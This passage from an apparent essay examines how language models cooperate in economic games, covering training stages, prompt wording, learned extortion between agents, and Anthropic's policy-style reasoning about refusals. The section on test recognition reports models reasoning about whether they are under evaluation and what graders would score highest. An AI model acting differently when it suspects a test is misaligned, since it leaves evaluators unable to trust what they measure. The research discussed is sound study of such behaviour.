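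In one of Liu and colleagues' games, a player could pay a cost to benefit two others. Models trained only to predict text, with no later training, paid about 54% of the time, whether the others gained 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times. People tend to cooperate more when the gains are larger, so in this game, at least, the models' behaviour looks more like random choice than imitation of human generosity.

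A model may also have learned the textbook answer in training, since many books and articles explain that defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma or that tit-for-tat does well in repeated play. Li and Shirado worried about this in their repeated game, so they didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be or even that the game would be repeated. They said only that future interactions were uncertain. This made it harder for the models to reproduce a known solution, but it also gave them little reason to take the future into account. In groups made up only of o1, cooperation stayed near 20%, which may show only that the models treated each round as a separate game.

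Training models to be helpful may also lead them to cooperate. Liu and colleagues could examine this because they had three versions of each of seven models: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on examples of good answers, and one further trained on preferences or rewards. The table shows how much cooperation changed, on average over six games, when a model could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two.

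| Stage of training | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Predicting text only** | −1 percentage point |
| **Also trained on example answers** | −8 points |
| **Also trained on preferences or rewards** | −11 points |

Both later versions also cooperated less on average than the original in all six games when they could see 40 rounds. In the game where one player pays to benefit two others, the cooperation rate fell from about 54% to 14% and then to 10%. Training for helpfulness did not make these models generally cooperative. It may have slightly increased cooperation in one-shot play, since models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 9 percentage points more in the public goods game than models trained only on examples. That difference disappeared when the game was repeated.

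These models are small, with at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Affonso's results suggest that training may work differently in larger ones. The four most capable Anthropic models in the study all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's and Google's models varied widely. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso therefore thinks each company's training matters more than a model's size, though the study doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. These results give little reason to expect the newer models released since then to behave like the old ones.

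Finally, a model may be reacting to particular words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When answering directly, the three larger models cooperated in every round, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or changed the size of the payoffs, but not when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

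The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, that pushed it towards cooperation. The model normally defected, but adjusting the strength of this pattern could move its choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. The pattern resembles what Aumann calls a mechanism, except that it is triggered by a word instead of an insult, and researchers can't adjust a human responder's pride this way. But finding the mechanism doesn't show that the model was ever rewarded for it, and without that evidence there is no reason to think the habit was a good rule anywhere.

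Wording can't explain all the cooperation, since Claude still cooperated when Affonso used neutral letters, but it does make earlier results harder to compare. Experimenters can easily test for its effect by changing two words and keeping the payoffs the same. If the model's behaviour changes, the model isn't responding only to the structure of the game.

### Training agents with different partners

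A direct test would assign agents to different training environments and then have them all play the same one-shot game, as Peysakhovich and Rand did with people. The closest experiment so far assigns agents to different training environments but does not then have them all play the same one-shot game.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple programs. Each program had fixed, randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Without being told which kind of partner they were facing, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

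Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that trained with the full mixture but were told at the start who each partner was. As in the sealed-envelope game, both players did better with less information.

Weis and colleagues traced the result to the way agents adapt to unknown partners. An agent that meets many such partners has to watch what each one does and adapt within the game. This makes it open to extortion, in which a partner behaves so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate more, while the partner keeps the larger share. To show this, the researchers froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to take advantage of it. When they trained two such extortioners together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that already know who their partner is have less need to adapt, so this process does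 not start.

The experiment shows that the training environment can determine whether the same learning method produces cooperators or defectors. It doesn't show that the agents keep cooperating in situations where it no longer benefits them, because Weis and colleagues tested them only in the 100-round game. They could test this by putting the cooperative agents in a one-round game, with a signal marking its length. If the agents had never seen that signal in training, cooperation would be a leftover habit, like running past the coin. Agents that had learned in training to defect when they saw it would have no such habit to carry over. The most revealing case would be one where one-round games are rare in training and telling them apart from longer games takes resources. An agent that still cooperated in the one-round games would then be rule rational in Aumann's sense.

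### When a model recognises the test

Aumann's explanation of refusals assumes that people respond to a contrived game as they would to ordinary bargaining. A language model may detect that a game is artificial and behave differently as a result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* cites a 2026 report by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that models sometimes reason about whether they are in training or under evaluation, and about which behaviour the likely grading system would score highest.

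If every training situation looks like a test, a policy that cooperates everywhere earns the same reward as one that cooperates only in situations that look like tests. The reward doesn't distinguish between them, just as it didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall. An economic game with options called J and F looks very much like a test, so a model that cooperates in one may have either policy, and more games of the same kind won't show which.

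Aumann's distinction between usual and contrived situations may also apply differently to language models. An anonymous game with stated payoffs is unusual for a person, but a language model may have spent much of its training on artificial, scored tasks. For such a model, a laboratory game may be closer to the usual case than a real negotiation on behalf of a customer. If so, a model that defects in a one-shot game would be following a rule that suits its usual environment, and the rule would be more likely to misfire outside the laboratory.

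Researchers can partly check for this by disguising the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story for two of the models they tested, and Llama-3.3-70B still mostly sustained cooperation while o1-mini still defected. That suggests the difference between them didn't depend on the wording of an economics experiment. But a story can also look like a test. A stronger check would resemble the dictator game at the bus stop, where people didn't know anyone was studying them.

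### One answer for everyone who asks

Developers can also ask a model to think in terms of rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat some replies as policies. The model should consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for them as a group.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a dangerous chemical. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of 990 people, but the other ten would each use it to do 20 units of harm. Answering everyone produces a net gain of 990 − 200 = 790 units, so the best policy is to answer. If each of the ten would do 500 units of harm, answering everyone produces a net loss of 4,010 units, so the best policy is to refuse, even though refusing is a bad act towards the 990 people who deserved an answer.

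Claude can't tell these people apart, so this is a case where situations look the same to the agent. Choosing case by case leads to the same answer as choosing a policy, because each sender has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the expected value of answering one sender is one-thousandth of the expected value of answering them all. Thinking about a policy makes it harder to forget people outside the conversation, but so far it doesn't change which reply is best.

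Choosing a policy instead of judging each message separately can change the reply when people respond to the policy. Suppose the harm from answering a dangerous person is again 20 units, but people learn that Claude answers anyone who claims to be a chemist. If 100 of the next 1,000 people who make that claim are dangerous, answering them all produces 900 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm, a net loss of 1,100. A model that judged each message by the old 1% figure would keep answering, while one that chose a policy would have to consider in advance who would take advantage of it, much as Harsanyi's rule utilitarian considers what farmers will plant if officials may take their harvest.

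A person who adopts a rule usually settles only their own conduct, so one voter can't gain much by deciding that everybody should vote. A developer can run many copies of the same model, and copies that receive the same message tend to answer in similar ways. The question "What would happen if everyone in this position did the same?" is therefore close to a literal description of the choice each copy faces. But considering that question is still an instruction about how to decide, and whether a model follows it in an unfamiliar situation depends on what it learned in training.
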